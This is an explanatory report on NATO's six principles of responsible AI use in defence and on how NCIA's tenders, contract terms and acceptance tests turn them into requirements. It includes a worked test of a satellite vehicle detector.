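# NATO's principles of responsible use of AI and how its communications agency applies them when buying systems

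## What the six principles say and who must apply them

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is a military alliance of 32 countries in Europe and North America, founded in 1949, whose members have promised to defend one another. Most of its military strength belongs to its members, but the alliance also has its own equipment, including many of the networks and command systems that let national forces work together. The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) buys, builds and runs much of this equipment. Members pay for many of these purchases through common funding, which consists of shared budgets that every member contributes to under an agreed formula.

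Two military commands head the structure that uses what NCIA delivers. Allied Command Operations, headquartered near Mons, Belgium, plans and runs NATO's operations. Allied Command Transformation, in Norfolk, Virginia, works on what the forces will need in the future. Its *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI projects across operations, education and capability development. In an account of an AI course for senior NATO leaders, NCIA put the alliance's investment in AI-enabled capabilities at over €1 billion and listed responsible use and legality among the challenges.

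NATO's defence ministers endorsed the alliance's first AI strategy in October 2021, which included six Principles of Responsible Use of AI in Defence. The alliance wanted such principles partly because of competition. Herzog and Kunertova (2024), in *NATO and Emerging Technologies*, drew on interviews with officials in Brussels and found a common view that NATO countries could steer the use of new military technology towards liberal democratic values if they invested in it. The officials thought accidents and unethical use would become more likely if autocracies moved first. This reasoning supports adopting AI both quickly and responsibly, and the strategy's aims include both.

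### The text of the principles

The public wording comes from a summary of the strategy. In it, NATO and its members commit to ensuring that the AI applications they "develop and consider for deployment" will follow the six principles at the various stages of their life. The phrase "consider for deployment" matters for a purchasing agency because it covers products that somebody else built.

The first principle, lawfulness, requires developers and users to follow national and international law, including international humanitarian law (the law on conduct in war) and human rights law, "as applicable". The qualifier is hard to avoid because the relevant law depends partly on what a system does. A tool that ranks targets will raise many questions of humanitarian law, while one that schedules spare parts will rarely raise any. Members have also joined different treaties, so the same system can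 be subject to different legal rules depending on whose staff use it. The United States, unlike most other allies, never ratified the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The principle creates no new law, so any project that breaches it also breaches an existing law.

The principle of responsibility and accountability requires AI to be built and used with "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and adds that "clear human responsibility shall apply". NATO did not specify who must exercise this judgement or bear this responsibility. The US Department of Defense had used nearly the same phrase about judgement and care in its own AI principles in February 2020, but it assigned the duty to its personnel. NATO, then an alliance of thirty states, could not so easily name who was responsible. The omission matters most for purchased systems, which pass through several organisations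 before anyone relies on them.

Explainability and traceability is the loosest of the six principles. It says applications will be "appropriately understandable and transparent", through review methods, sources and procedures, and through verification, assessment and validation at NATO level, national level or both. It doesn't say who must be able to understand them. An operator needs to know when to distrust an output. After an accident, an investigator needs to reconstruct what happened, and an engineer may need to know what data went into training. A supplier could meet one of these needs without meeting the other two. Although the principle's title includes traceability, its text doesn't explicitly require anyone to keep records.

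The reliability principle is written much more like an engineering requirement. Every application will have "explicit, well-defined use cases", and its safety, security and robustness will be subject to testing and assurance within those use cases throughout its life, including through established NATO or national certification procedures. The principle sets no threshold, so the buyer must decide how robust is robust enough. It also depends on somebody writing down the use case, which is simple enough for software that detects ships in satellite images. A general-purpose language model, however, has no defined use until a buyer gives it one, and its users may then start using it for other things.

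Governability means that a system must allow for "appropriate human-machine interaction", for detecting and avoiding unintended consequences, and for taking steps when it shows unintended behaviour. NATO gives disengagement and deactivation only as examples of such steps, so a supplier could argue for another remedy. A tester can still check most of this by provoking a fault and seeing whether an operator notices it and can stop the system. "Appropriate" is again vague because it doesn't specify whether a human must approve each action or only be able to interrupt the system.

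The bias mitigation principle is a commitment to take "proactive steps" to minimise unintended bias in development, use and data sets. This is a duty of effort, so a team that took sensible steps and still delivered a skewed system has arguably complied. The word "unintended" leaves room for deliberate weighting, such as designing a warning system to accept many false alarms in order to miss fewer real threats. Elsewhere in the summary, NATO explains that it means biases against individual traits such as gender, ethnicity or personal attributes. In many military systems, other biases may be more common, such as those in a detector trained on images of one climate and used in another. The principle's wording is broad enough to cover these, but NATO's explanation does not mention them.

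### Their standing

The principles are a political commitment. Ministers endorsed them, no parliament ratified them, and the public text provides for no penalty, complaints procedure or court. NATO says they are based on its existing ethical, legal and policy commitments and "do not affect or supersede existing obligations and commitments", national or international. They are a baseline that member states may exceed, and NATO noted at the time that some members already had their own principles. If a country falls short, the other members can object, but the principles give them no means of enforcement.

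The six principles apply to all types of AI applications and across the whole life of a capability, so they cover a translation tool in a headquarters as much as a weapon. The public summary of NATO's October 2022 autonomy plan applies all six to AI-enabled autonomous systems. For lethal autonomous weapons, it adds the guiding principles that parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed in 2019, which affirm that humanitarian law continues to apply in full.

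In a sentence separate from the six principles, NATO promises that it "will conduct appropriate risk and/or impact assessments prior to deploying AI capabilities". This promise is in some ways firmer than the principles, because it specifies who must act and by when. However, it does not extend to NATO's members, and NATO did not undertake to publish the results. The wording "and/or" also lets the assessor choose between two rather different exercises. A risk assessment examines what could go wrong and how badly, while an impact assessment usually starts from the people whom a system will affect.

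### The review board and the missing standard

On 13 October 2022, a year after adopting the principles, NATO's defence ministers agreed to set up the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board. Its founding text lists three aims: to build trust among the public, innovators and military users; to guide adoption by translating the principles into usable standards and good practice; and to act as a forum for members and NATO bodies. Each member nominates one person, who may come from government, academia, business or civil society and work in any field from computer science to philosophy. According to NATO (2023), the representatives at the first meeting included lawyers, engineers, military personnel and ethics experts, and Finland and Sweden, which were not yet members, attended as invitees.

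Despite its name, the review board is given no power in its founding text to examine projects and reject them. The text describes its work with the verbs "guide", "create", "support", "collect" and "share". Instead, the leaders of AI use cases and the owners of projects "will periodically complete self-assessments on adherence" to the principles. NATO did not specify publicly how often they must do this, who reads the assessments, or what happens after a poor one. Self-assessment is sensible in some ways, since the project team knows the system best and a form can prompt it to ask questions early, but the same people are also responsible for delivering on time.

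However, NATO told the board that nothing it produces may put "unnecessary barriers" in the way of adopting AI "at the speed of relevance". This can be read as a sensible limit on paperwork, and the word "unnecessary" lets the board defend barriers it thinks necessary. The board's minutes are not public, so how it has balanced speed against such barriers is unknown.

Its first task was to develop a certification standard for responsible AI. The founding text makes clear that this was to be a process standard, which sets out what checks an organisation should make, at what stage and with what evidence, but not how well the finished product must perform. A certificate would have shown that a team followed the steps, but a buyer would still have needed tests of the system itself. The standard was to be compulsory for NATO's own bodies "once issued" and optional for member states.

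Work on the standard started on 7 February 2023. NATO announced that the standard would turn the principles into "concrete checks and balances", notably on governability, traceability and reliability, and that it was due by the end of the year. C4ISRNET reported that on 28 November 2023 David van Weel, then the NATO assistant secretary general in charge of the subject, still expected it by then.

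No public record shows that NATO ever issued the certification standard. In May 2024 Nguyen (2024), a NATO headquarters adviser, presented the board's work on standards, assessments and toolkits to an outside audience in *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*, but the presentation's list of 2023 policy milestones did not include the standard. A list of AI news kept by NATO's library, as of October 2025, records the start of the work but not its completion. The best evidence is the timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption* (2026), updated on 9 November 2026. It also records the start of the work, in February 2023, but not its completion, though it does include the launch of a web portal in March 2026.

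The lack of a published standard does not prove that none exists. NATO may have finished it and kept it internal, as it did with a related responsible AI toolkit made with the United States. A Pentagon official described that toolkit as not publicly available in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency — even allies*. The board may also have turned to such tools instead and let the standard lapse. Either way, companies that want to sell AI to NATO have no published standard to follow, and outsiders cannot tell whether the duty that was to begin "once issued" has begun.

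### The revised strategy of 2024 and what followed

NATO's leaders endorsed a revised AI strategy at their Washington summit in July 2024. It keeps the six principles unchanged and the four aims almost unchanged. Most of the new material is about generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, code, images or sound. In the public summary, NATO calls it "vital" to use these technologies, where applicable, as soon as possible, and distinguishes narrow AI, designed for specific tasks, from multi-purpose frontier models, which carry different risks. NATO also names problems that the 2021 text did not address, including accountability when humans and machines work as a team and the use of civilian products in war. The principles still require well-defined use cases, which are harder to specify for models marketed as general-purpose.

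NATO's additions on method are more useful to anyone who buys systems. NATO wants a growing range of standards, assessment templates and review processes. It also wants an alliance-wide landscape for testing, evaluation, verification and validation, drawing on test centres affiliated with DIANA, its accelerator for defence start-ups. According to NATO, that network had grown to 182 centres by March 2024. Under the revised strategy, allied testing facilities "need to be able to determine" whether an application can be used safely and in accordance with the principles, which treats the principles as something a laboratory can check. But NATO concedes in the same summary that it must strengthen its understanding of which services, skilled testers and certification functions exist. The summary neither repeats nor withdraws the 2021 promise of assessments before deployment.

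The AI strategy does not seem to have been revised since July 2024, as the timeline of November 2026 still lists that version as the latest. In February 2025 the North Atlantic Council, NATO's main decision-making body, approved a data strategy, but NATO's summary of it covers data quality, sharing and governance and describes no change to the principles. At The Hague in June 2025, leaders endorsed a plan to get new technology into the armed forces within 24 months at most, which shortens the time available for any assessment.

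The nearest thing to a new AI policy is a passage in the Alliance Digital Strategy of January 2026. In it, NATO (2026) directs that the wide use of AI in its digital services "shall be promoted and accelerated, with consideration for" the principles. The 2021 wording was "in accordance with". The new wording is weaker, and a supplier's lawyer might use the difference. But this may just be loose drafting, since the same strategy elsewhere lists "adhering to principles of responsible use" among the alliance's priorities. NATO's choice of progress measures is more revealing. They include gains in operational effectiveness from AI but not adherence to the principles, though later plans may add further measures.

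### Who answers for what

The two strategy summaries and the board's founding text do not divide the principles among the organisations that handle a purchased system, so the division has to depend on what each party controls. For example, in image analysis, one of the fields in which NATO was piloting AI in 2023, a program that NCIA bought might begin to label civilian lorries as military ones.

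The supplier chose the training data and knows, or should know, where the program performs badly. But only NATO and its members made the 2021 commitment. A company has to do only what the law and its contract require, which is why the clauses NCIA writes matter so much. They matter more as NATO buys more finished products. Under the NATO digital strategy, NATO bodies should obtain capabilities as services where possible. Otherwise, they should adopt what the alliance or its members already own, then buy off the shelf, and create something new only as a last resort. In most of these cases, the important design decisions are made before the contract is signed.

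NCIA is part of NATO, so the commitment applies to it. When it runs the purchase, it writes the use case into the specification, decides what evidence to ask for and tests what is delivered. If nobody asked how the program performs on civilian traffic, the buyer is at fault, though perhaps not NCIA alone, because the military users supply the requirement. It is not clear from the public text whether the "project owner" who fills in the self-assessment is an NCIA manager or an officer in the command that asked for the system.

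The command that uses the program is then responsible for ensuring that analysts know its limits and use it for the purpose that NCIA tested, and that someone switches it off when its labels are wrong. No supplier can deliver "appropriate levels of judgment and care" with the software. Above the agency and the commands, the heads of NATO bodies jointly carry out the digital strategy under the Secretary General's oversight. The Digital Policy Committee, on which the member countries sit, reports progress to the Council.

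Member states collectively govern NATO, pay for common purchases and nominate the review board. Each is also responsible for its own forces and national purchases, where use of the board's tools is voluntary. The principles in NATO's digital strategy are advisory for members in general but mandatory for a country that joins the federated networks for NATO-led operations. The stated reason is interoperability. On responsible AI, the principles require only the "consideration" already described.

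The value of a voluntary baseline depends on whether members still agree with it, and the position of the largest member, the United States, has changed. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Tallinn think tank ICDS, says the second Trump administration has set aside many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy in favour of speed and competition with China. European governments had assumed that AI-enabled weapons bought from the United States would keep complying with the common principles. Buyers who want that assurance now have reason to require compliance in the contract.

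## What NCIA's tenders and contracts require of suppliers

The rules for NCIA's contracts changed on 22 July 2025, when the North Atlantic Council issued the Procurement Policy for NATO Common Funding. The policy governs what NCIA and other NATO bodies buy with NATO's shared budgets. Purchases that began earlier stay under the old procedures, according to NCIA's web page for suppliers, *Procurement*. These purchases include Maven, the AI-enabled command software that NCIA bought from the American company Palantir in the spring of 2025.

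NCIA's *NATO Procurement Policy*, a summary for industry, lists the policy's five aims: performance and delivery, open and fair competition, transparency, good governance, and efficiency and proportionality. NCIA describes good governance as integrity, accountability and zero tolerance for corruption, all of which concern the conduct of buyers and sellers more than the behaviour of a product. None of the five aims deals with AI, so the tender or the contract has to include the AI principles.

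### From notice to contract

NCIA normally announces a competitive purchase in a notice before it sends out the full tender. Some notices also let companies comment on the contract. In one, NCIA (2026) asked suppliers for feedback on its draft terms, including any that might affect competition, pricing, the allocation of risk or data sovereignty. It would not count the replies when choosing a winner, but it might invite suppliers to individual meetings. When buying AI, NCIA can use such a request to find out easily whether companies will, for example, disclose how they trained a model. Companies can also use the request to persuade NCIA to drop such a demand.

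NCIA's *Invitation For Bids* (2026) for counter-drone systems, dated 6 February, shows what a tender package contains. Book I holds the bidding instructions, with a general part that NCIA uses for every competition and a project-specific part. Book II is the draft contract, made up of a price schedule, special terms, general terms and a statement of work with a system specification. For AI, the bidding instructions can regulate how companies use it, the contract terms can allocate rights and liability, and the statement of work can specify what the product must do.

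NCIA attached the September 2025 edition of its general bidding instructions to its *Invitation For Bids* (2026), dated 2 June, for user access modules, a kind of network equipment. Under those instructions, documents that a tender cites but does not include are "for information only" during the bidding period, because NCIA has supposedly copied everything relevant into the package. A statement of work that only cites NATO's AI principles would therefore give bidders little to design for or price, so the drafter has to spell out the requirements.

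NCIA then evaluates the bids by one of two main methods. Under "lowest price technically compliant", it chooses the cheapest bid that meets every requirement. A supplier that offers better explanations of its model's outputs than the tender demands gains nothing from them. Under "best value", NCIA combines price and quality. The September 2025 edition sets out the calculation:

Price score = 100 × (1 − bid price ÷ (2 × average bid price))

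Final score = z × price score + (1 − z) × technical score

Here z is the weight of price, and the technical score is a weighted sum of scores on separate criteria. Suppose price counts for half and a criterion on responsible AI makes up 5% of the technical score. If two bids are otherwise equal but one gets full marks on that criterion and the other gets none, their final scores differ by 2.5 points. The worse bid can close this gap with a price that is lower by 10% of the average bid. But NCIA treats scores within one point of each other as a tie and awards the contract to the bid with the higher technical score, so the worse bid would have to be cheaper by more than 14% of the average bid to win. A small criterion can decide a close contest, but a large enough discount will outweigh it, so NCIA should make any safeguard it considers essential a mandatory requirement.

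The counter-drone tender used both methods. NCIA defined nine combinations of equipment and scenario, such as vehicle-mounted systems for protecting convoys, and planned to award up to two framework contracts for each, one by each method. It required neither an oral presentation nor a technical demonstration from bidders, so the evaluators judge written bids. The orders include testing, but only after NCIA has chosen the supplier.

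An omission is hard to repair late in the process. In a lowest-price competition, NCIA may hold discussions with the apparent winner before signature, but only "within the boundaries of the solicitation documents". Under the June tender's framework contract, NCIA can then place orders worth up to €12 million over a period of up to five years, so terms drafted in 2026 could still apply to equipment that NATO orders in 2031.

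### The AI clause in the bidding instructions

NCIA's General Bidding Instructions of July 2026 contain a recently added clause on AI, in Section 2, paragraph 21. The September 2025 edition, which NCIA was still attaching to a tender in June 2026, has twenty headings in Section 2, and none mentions AI. NATO adopted the principles almost five years before the July 2026 edition.

The clause covers AI that a company uses to prepare its bid, develop its solution or deliver the contract, and it sets NATO's principles as the standard for that use. NCIA may disqualify a bidder or terminate a contract for a breach. The bidder remains accountable for everything it submits, including AI-generated material.

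The rule on accountability is the easiest to apply. Under the principle that "clear human responsibility shall apply", a company cannot blame the software if its bid includes a past project or test result that a language model invented. Other principles fit bid-writing less well. It is hard to say, for example, what governability requires of a program that drafts a cover letter, beyond someone reading the letter before sending it. A more practical danger is that an employee will paste tender documents into a public chatbot. That could break a rule already in the September 2025 edition, which required companies to use the documents only to prepare a response and to protect them according to their classification.

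Suppliers are "expected" to comply with the principles. This is weaker than "shall", the word NCIA uses for most duties in its bidding instructions. A company in a dispute could argue that an expectation is not an obligation, and using "shall" here too would remove that doubt. NCIA could reasonably reply that it attached penalties to the clause and that it uses "expected" elsewhere for duties it plainly regards as compulsory. On its *Terms and Conditions* page, where suppliers can download its standard documents, NCIA says that companies are "expected" to act with honesty, fairness and integrity under the supplier code of conduct, and that adherence to the code is a requirement for doing business with the agency.

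A larger weakness is that the clause requires no evidence. A bidder does not have to list the AI tools it used, explain how it checked their output or name the person responsible. NCIA would probably learn of a breach only through an obvious mistake, a whistleblower or a competitor's complaint. It could easily ask for more, because it already collects signed statements on other subjects. Its June tender includes forms for a list of prospective subcontractors and a self-attestation on safeguarding NATO information. A similar form for AI would give NCIA a specific statement to hold a company to, though it would not prove that the company had behaved well.

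The clause is also about the supplier's use of AI, while NATO's principles are mostly about systems that NATO and its members will use. A company could write its bid without AI, follow the clause and still deliver a target-recognition program that nobody can explain. The gap is narrower for services, because the clause covers AI used to deliver the contract. It applies, for example, if a company runs its own model to analyse satellite images and sends NATO the results. If the company sells NATO the same model to run in a NATO data centre, the clause seems to cover only the AI tools that the company used in its own work. A lawyer might argue that developing a solution with AI includes training the model that goes into it, but that reading is strained and a buyer should not rely on it.

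The threat of termination may be hard to carry out too. Under the September 2025 edition, the special and general terms in Book II govern the resulting contract, and the edition does not list the bidding instructions among the governing documents. If the July 2026 edition keeps that structure, NCIA would want a matching right of termination in Book II before it ended a signed contract over a breach. The remedies for disqualification and termination also differ. A disqualified bidder could presumably use NCIA's published dispute procedure, which covers the competition but excludes disputes about performance after the award.

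Finally, many purchases may fall outside the clause. The General Bidding Instructions apply to purchases made by NATO Competitive Procurement, the policy's standard method. For off-the-shelf products and services worth between €1.6 million and €3.2 million, NCIA may instead use limited competition or a "pre-competed award". It may use pre-competed awards up to €9.6 million, above which only full competition is allowed. NCIA can also buy from a single source with justification. The clause does not automatically apply to these other methods, although NCIA can add the same wording to their documents. Under its digital strategy, NATO prefers finished products to new ones, so NCIA could buy a good deal of commercial AI without the clause.

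### The general terms and their AI subset

The general terms are a better place for rules about the product, because they become part of the contract. They consist of a core for every contract and six subsets for particular kinds of purchase. One subset is for "Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems or AI-Enabled Services", and the others are for services, equipment, off-the-shelf software or licences, software developed for NATO, and cloud services. NCIA's terms page gives only the title of the AI subset, not its requirements.

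The title still matters because it covers systems as well as services, which gives NCIA a place in its standard contract for the product-related duties that the bidding clause omits. But the six categories overlap. A language model that NATO staff reach over the internet is an AI system, a cloud service and perhaps an off-the-shelf licence. A drone detector may be an AI system inside a piece of equipment, and if the person preparing the tender classifies it as equipment, they may not attach the AI subset. The terms page does not specify whether several subsets can apply to one contract or which takes priority if they conflict.

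A reader comparing the subset with the principles can look for a few specific duties. Traceability requires the supplier to document the model and its training data, and to give NATO the right to keep and inspect logs. Reliability depends on the supplier giving notice before it changes the model, because tests of the old version may reveal little about the new one. For governability, NATO needs the right to switch the system off without owing damages, as well as prompt reports of incidents. For bias mitigation, it needs information about where the system performs badly. Responsibility depends largely on liability, because a contract that caps the supplier's liability at a small sum leaves NATO with most of the cost of a failure, regardless of the principles. Lawfulness is the simplest to cover, because standard contracts already require suppliers to obey the law.

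The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the US government, has proposed a more direct approach. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026) is a draft clause that contracting officers would have to insert in every tender and contract for AI capabilities. It would regulate the AI system that the government receives and override the vendor's own terms. GSA had revised the draft by August. EPIC (2026), a US privacy group, and three other organisations welcomed several of the changes but asked GSA to remove its "unbiased AI principles", which they considered ill-defined. NCIA would face the same objection if it copied NATO's bias principle into a contract, because suppliers cannot price a duty to take "proactive steps" unless the steps are listed.

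### Special terms and vendors' own terms

NCIA never edits its general terms for a single contract. It makes changes through special terms, which it says can add to, modify or replace a general term. Similarly, the project-specific part of the bidding instructions prevails over the general part if the two conflict.

This flexibility can help or harm responsible AI. A contracting officer could use special terms to require notice of every model update for a system that supports targeting, and to waive that requirement for one that sorts invoices. The officer could also delete an audit right because the only willing supplier refused it. NCIA publishes sample special terms for information, but the terms that apply to a given contract are in its tender package. The cover letter of the June tender prohibited publishing the package on the internet. Outsiders cannot tell from the standard terms alone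 which of them remain in a given contract.

The terms page refers to general and special "terms and conditions", but both 2026 tenders refer to general and special "provisions", so it is unclear whether they mean the same text. "Provisions" may only be an older label for it, or NCIA may still have been using an older text without the AI subset. A bidder should check the version attached to the tender before relying on the website.

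Vendors' own terms are a particular problem with commercial AI because some can conflict with the principles. A vendor will often supply a licence, an acceptable-use policy and a clause that lets it update or withdraw the model. If the vendor can replace the model without notice, NATO cannot keep testing the system within its defined use case. The acceptable-use policy may also forbid the military use for which NATO is buying the product.

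NCIA can formally accept such conditions by writing them into the special terms as additions or replacements. In an older version of its standard terms for small purchases, NCIA rejected any other terms unless it had agreed to them in writing. On the bid forms in the June 2026 tender, NCIA also asks companies to disclose any supplemental agreements it would have to sign. The related heading in the bidding instructions mentions export control, so a vendor might not think to disclose its acceptable-use policy. The officer should ask for all of the vendor's terms before evaluating the bid. Otherwise, NCIA may first learn of some terms when a user clicks to accept them during installation.

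### Purchases of up to €1.6 million

For purchases worth up to about €1.6 million, NCIA normally uses standalone purchase-order terms instead of the general and special terms. The AI subset is part of the general terms, so it does not apply to these purchases by default. NCIA can also choose how it makes them and need not use the competitive method to which the bidding clause applies. An AI purchase of this size can therefore be covered by neither of the standard documents in which NCIA deals with AI.

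The threshold is high for software. At a hypothetical €30 per user per month, a year's licences for 4,000 people would cost €1.44 million, so a headquarters could give all its staff a general-purpose assistant without reaching the threshold.

NCIA's description of its current purchase-order terms does not mention AI, though the terms themselves might. The older version required the contractor and its subcontractors to obey all applicable laws and regulations, and it incorporated the supplier code by reference. The duty to obey the law covers much of the lawfulness principle but not the other five, because the principles are a political commitment and not a law. As NCIA summarises it, the supplier code concerns honest business conduct and compliance with laws and contracts, so a company could satisfy it while selling a badly tested model.

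The simplest remedy would be for NCIA to attach a short AI annex to every purchase order for a product containing AI. The paperwork should be proportionate to the product's risk, so a transcription tool would need less than a command system. Price is a poor guide to that risk, because a cheap program that summarises intelligence reports could do more harm than an expensive one that forecasts demand for spare parts.

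### What to check before release

Before releasing a tender or purchase order for a product that may contain AI, a contracting officer should check the following:

- Ask the technical team whether any component uses AI, including features that the vendor could switch on later. If so, attach the AI subset even if the purchase is classed as equipment or cloud services.
- Confirm that the package contains the July 2026 bidding instructions or a later edition, and that the project-specific part does not weaken the AI clause.
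- Copy each relevant principle into the package as a concrete demand, and state what evidence the bidder must submit.
- Make sure that Book II gives NCIA a right to terminate for the breaches that the bidding instructions mention.
- Record who approved any special term that removes or softens an AI safeguard, and why.
- Obtain the vendor's licence and acceptable-use policy, and reject or amend in writing anything that blocks testing, logging or the intended use.
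- For a standalone purchase order, add the AI terms by hand.

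## Turning a principle into a requirement and a test

If a statement of work told a supplier only to "comply with NATO's principles", two competent testers could reach opposite verdicts on the same system, because words such as "appropriate" can be interpreted in different ways. A tester needs to know what to measure, under what conditions, and which result counts as a failure. Some questions have no numerical answer, so the buyer also has to decide in advance who will judge them.

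These details depend on what the system is for. Suppose NCIA buys a tool that finds vehicles in satellite images and marks them for an analyst to check. The tool, its requirements and its test results are invented to show what a drafter could write for each principle.

| Principle | Requirement in the statement of work | Evidence from the supplier | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Before acceptance, the supplier shall describe every function and known limit of the tool in enough detail for a legal review | Description of functions, limits and rights to the training data | NATO's legal advisers, and national ones where national forces use the tool |
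| Responsibility and accountability | The tool shall send no detection to another system until a named analyst confirms it | Demonstration and list of user roles | NCIA's testers for the function; the command for the choice of analysts |
| Explainability and traceability | The tool shall record the image, model version, confidence score and analyst's decision for every detection | Sample records and documentation of the training data | NCIA's engineers for the records; analysts for whether they understand the output |
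| Reliability | The tool shall find at least 90% of vehicles in each listed condition | Supplier's own test report, and a copy of the tool for NCIA to test | NCIA's test team |
| Governability | The tool shall stop within ten seconds of an operator's command | Test procedure and results | NCIA's testers, working with operators |
| Bias mitigation | The supplier shall report error rates by region, season and vehicle type, and explain or correct large differences | Breakdown of the training data and the results | NCIA's test team for the rates; the command for what it can tolerate |

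### Measurement and judgement

Reliability is the principle that comes closest to being testable by measurement alone. Once the buyer has chosen a threshold and a set of images, a laboratory can determine whether the tool passes. Choosing the threshold is harder, because it depends on how much harm a missed vehicle would do and how many false alarms the analysts have time to check. The principle also covers security. In its 2021 strategy, NATO called for security certification requirements for AI, including tailored audits for "stress-testing". A full test would therefore include attempts to fool the tool with decoys or tamper with its data.

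Governability and bias mitigation are partly measurable. A tester can time a shutdown, but someone has to judge whether analysts get enough time and information to overrule the tool. A tester can compare error rates between regions or seasons, but the buyer has to choose which groups to compare and how large a difference to accept.

The other principles depend mostly on legal or command judgement. A command could use the same tool to count lorries at a border crossing or to help choose targets, so the supplier can give the lawyers facts but can't certify that every later use will be lawful. On responsibility, NCIA can test whether the software blocks an unconfirmed detection, but not whether the analyst who clicks "confirm" next year will have looked at the image. On explainability, an engineer can check that the records are complete, but only the people who use an explanation can tell whether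 they understand it.

### An invented acceptance test

For the detection test, the invented statement of work requires a rate of at least 90%. Because a tool might do well on one set of images by luck, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval must also be at or above 90%. This interval is a range of plausible values for the tool's true detection rate. A common way to calculate it is the Wilson formula:

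Interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of vehicles the tool found, n is the number of vehicles in the test, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

The test images contain 500 vehicles and the tool finds 465 of them, or 93%. The interval runs from about 90.4% to 94.9%, so the tool passes. The minimum to pass is 464 vehicles. This rule is fairly strict on suppliers, because a tool with a true rate of 93% would fail about four times in ten by chance. More test images would reduce that risk, but somebody has to find and label them.

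Of the 500 vehicles, 80 were in snow. The tool found only 62 of these, or 77.5%, with an interval of about 67% to 85%. It found 403 of the other 420, or 96%, so the pooled figure hid the failure in snow. A headquarters that used the tool to watch northern Norway in winter might miss more than one vehicle in five. The tool would fail if the statement of work applied the threshold to each listed condition, but NCIA would have weak grounds for rejecting it if the threshold applied only to all the images together.

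Testing each condition separately leaves fewer vehicles in each group, so a tool has to score higher to pass. With 80 vehicles in snow, it would have to find 78, or 97.5%. For 93% to be enough, the test set would need nearly 400 vehicles in snow. NCIA should also list the conditions before the test, since anyone who divides the results in enough ways will find a weak group by chance.

The detection rate does not count false alarms, so a program that marked every patch of ground would score 100%. The statement of work therefore needs a second limit, such as no more than one false mark in ten. The Wilson formula assumes that each vehicle is an independent trial. Forty lorries in one car park share the same light and background, so the uncertainty is larger than the formula gives unless the images come from many places and dates.

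### Whether the snow failure is a matter of reliability or bias

If the defined use case includes snow, the tool falls short on reliability. It is less clear whether it also falls short on bias mitigation, because NATO's explanation of that principle mentions only individual traits. But the principle's own wording is broad enough to cover a training set with few winter images, and the broader reading seems better, since many military systems never process data about individuals.

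A reviewer applying the reliability principle asks whether the tool works in snow, while one applying bias mitigation asks whether the supplier took proactive steps, such as counting the winter images in its training data. A supplier that found too few winter images, tried to fix the shortage and warned NCIA might satisfy the bias principle even if its tool still failed the snow test. The drafter can avoid most disputes over which principle applies by writing the snow threshold into the statement of work, because the supplier must then meet it under either one. If the drafter leaves snow out of the use case, the tool can pass, but the command must then stop analysts from relying on it in winter.

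Personal traits can still matter for a tool that detects only vehicles. If it often mistook a farm truck common in one ethnic group's villages for a military vehicle, people there would face a greater risk from its errors. A test that grouped images only by weather would not reveal the problem.

### Testing the shutdown and the records

In the shutdown test, an operator tells the tool to stop while it is processing a large batch of images. The tool must stop within ten seconds and send nothing more to other systems. Testers repeat this under a heavy load and with a broken network connection. They also make the tool mark shadows as vehicles, without warning the operators, to see whether anyone notices. If the tool stops successfully in all of twenty trials, the lower end of the Wilson interval for the success rate is only 84%. Raising it to 99% would take 381 successes without a failure, so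 testers should automate the stop command and save the operators' time for the faults that people have to notice.

For the logging test, a tester picks 50 detections at random. An engineer who did not work on the tool then tries to reconstruct each one from the records alone, including which version of the model made it and what the analyst decided. The tool fails if a single record is missing. The tester also logs in as an ordinary user and tries to delete an entry. This test is weak evidence of explainability, because a complete record of what the model did may not show why it marked a particular object.

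### What to retest after an update

A pass applies only to the version NCIA tested. If the supplier retrains the model, NCIA should repeat the detection and false-alarm tests in every condition, because an update that helps in snow might make the tool worse in deserts. Some of the test images should be new, since a supplier that has seen the old ones can tune the tool to them. NCIA should also check that the tool still stops on command and that the records show the new version number.

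If the supplier changes only the interface or the logging software, the full shutdown and logging tests matter most, and a small sample of images can confirm that detection still works. When the software stays the same but the images come from a new satellite or region, the system needs another detection test. A new purpose, such as choosing targets, calls for another legal review and a new decision by the command, even if every measured score is the same.

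### What NCIA has asked suppliers for

NCIA's most explicit known request concerns missile defence. The agency does not seem to have published the text, but a contractor posted a copy on a recruitment site in May 2026. According to EMW's *Ballistic Missile Defence (BMD) Feasibility Study* (2026), NCIA wanted a team to study uses of AI, build software prototypes and develop "a responsible AI framework" aligned with NATO's principles but tailored to missile defence. A general framework would be of little help because operators may have only minutes to respond to a missile, and the framework must specify how much human approval is "appropriate" at that speed.

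The second of the year's two deliveries, due on 15 December 2026, includes documentation on "ethics, explainability, and governance considerations". The description of this item does not mention reliability or bias mitigation, though the team must also deliver a beta prototype with "demonstrated performance" in chosen scenarios. NCIA sets no numerical threshold for either the framework or the prototype. The project team reviews each delivery and the contractor corrects it, but the project manager, who also oversees the work day to day, must approve it before it is accepted. Signed acceptance of this delivery releases half of the year's payment.

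A feasibility study can reasonably omit thresholds, since nobody can set a detection rate before choosing what the system should detect. The optional work for 2027 includes a validation report and trials with operators, and the option for 2028 includes an updated framework with lessons learned. Neither option sets thresholds, and NCIA may decide not to buy them. In the missile-defence study, NCIA has turned the principles into a deliverable but has not stated a standard by which a reviewer could reject a poor one.

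Two requests for information from 2026 do not mention the principles. In *Agentic Communication Information Platform* (2026), dated 14 July, NCIA sought a service that would send alerts from open sources to senior leaders' phones and laptops. "Agentic" AI carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Here it would process incoming data, rank events and trigger automated responses to urgent alerts. The only figure under performance requirements is availability of at least 99.5%, which allows about 44 hours of downtime a year and does not limit false alerts. NCIA did ask for administrators to control the logs and for AI to compare independent sources, which could support traceability and reliability. But it asked companies about security, subcontractors, incidents and price, not about how they would test the AI.

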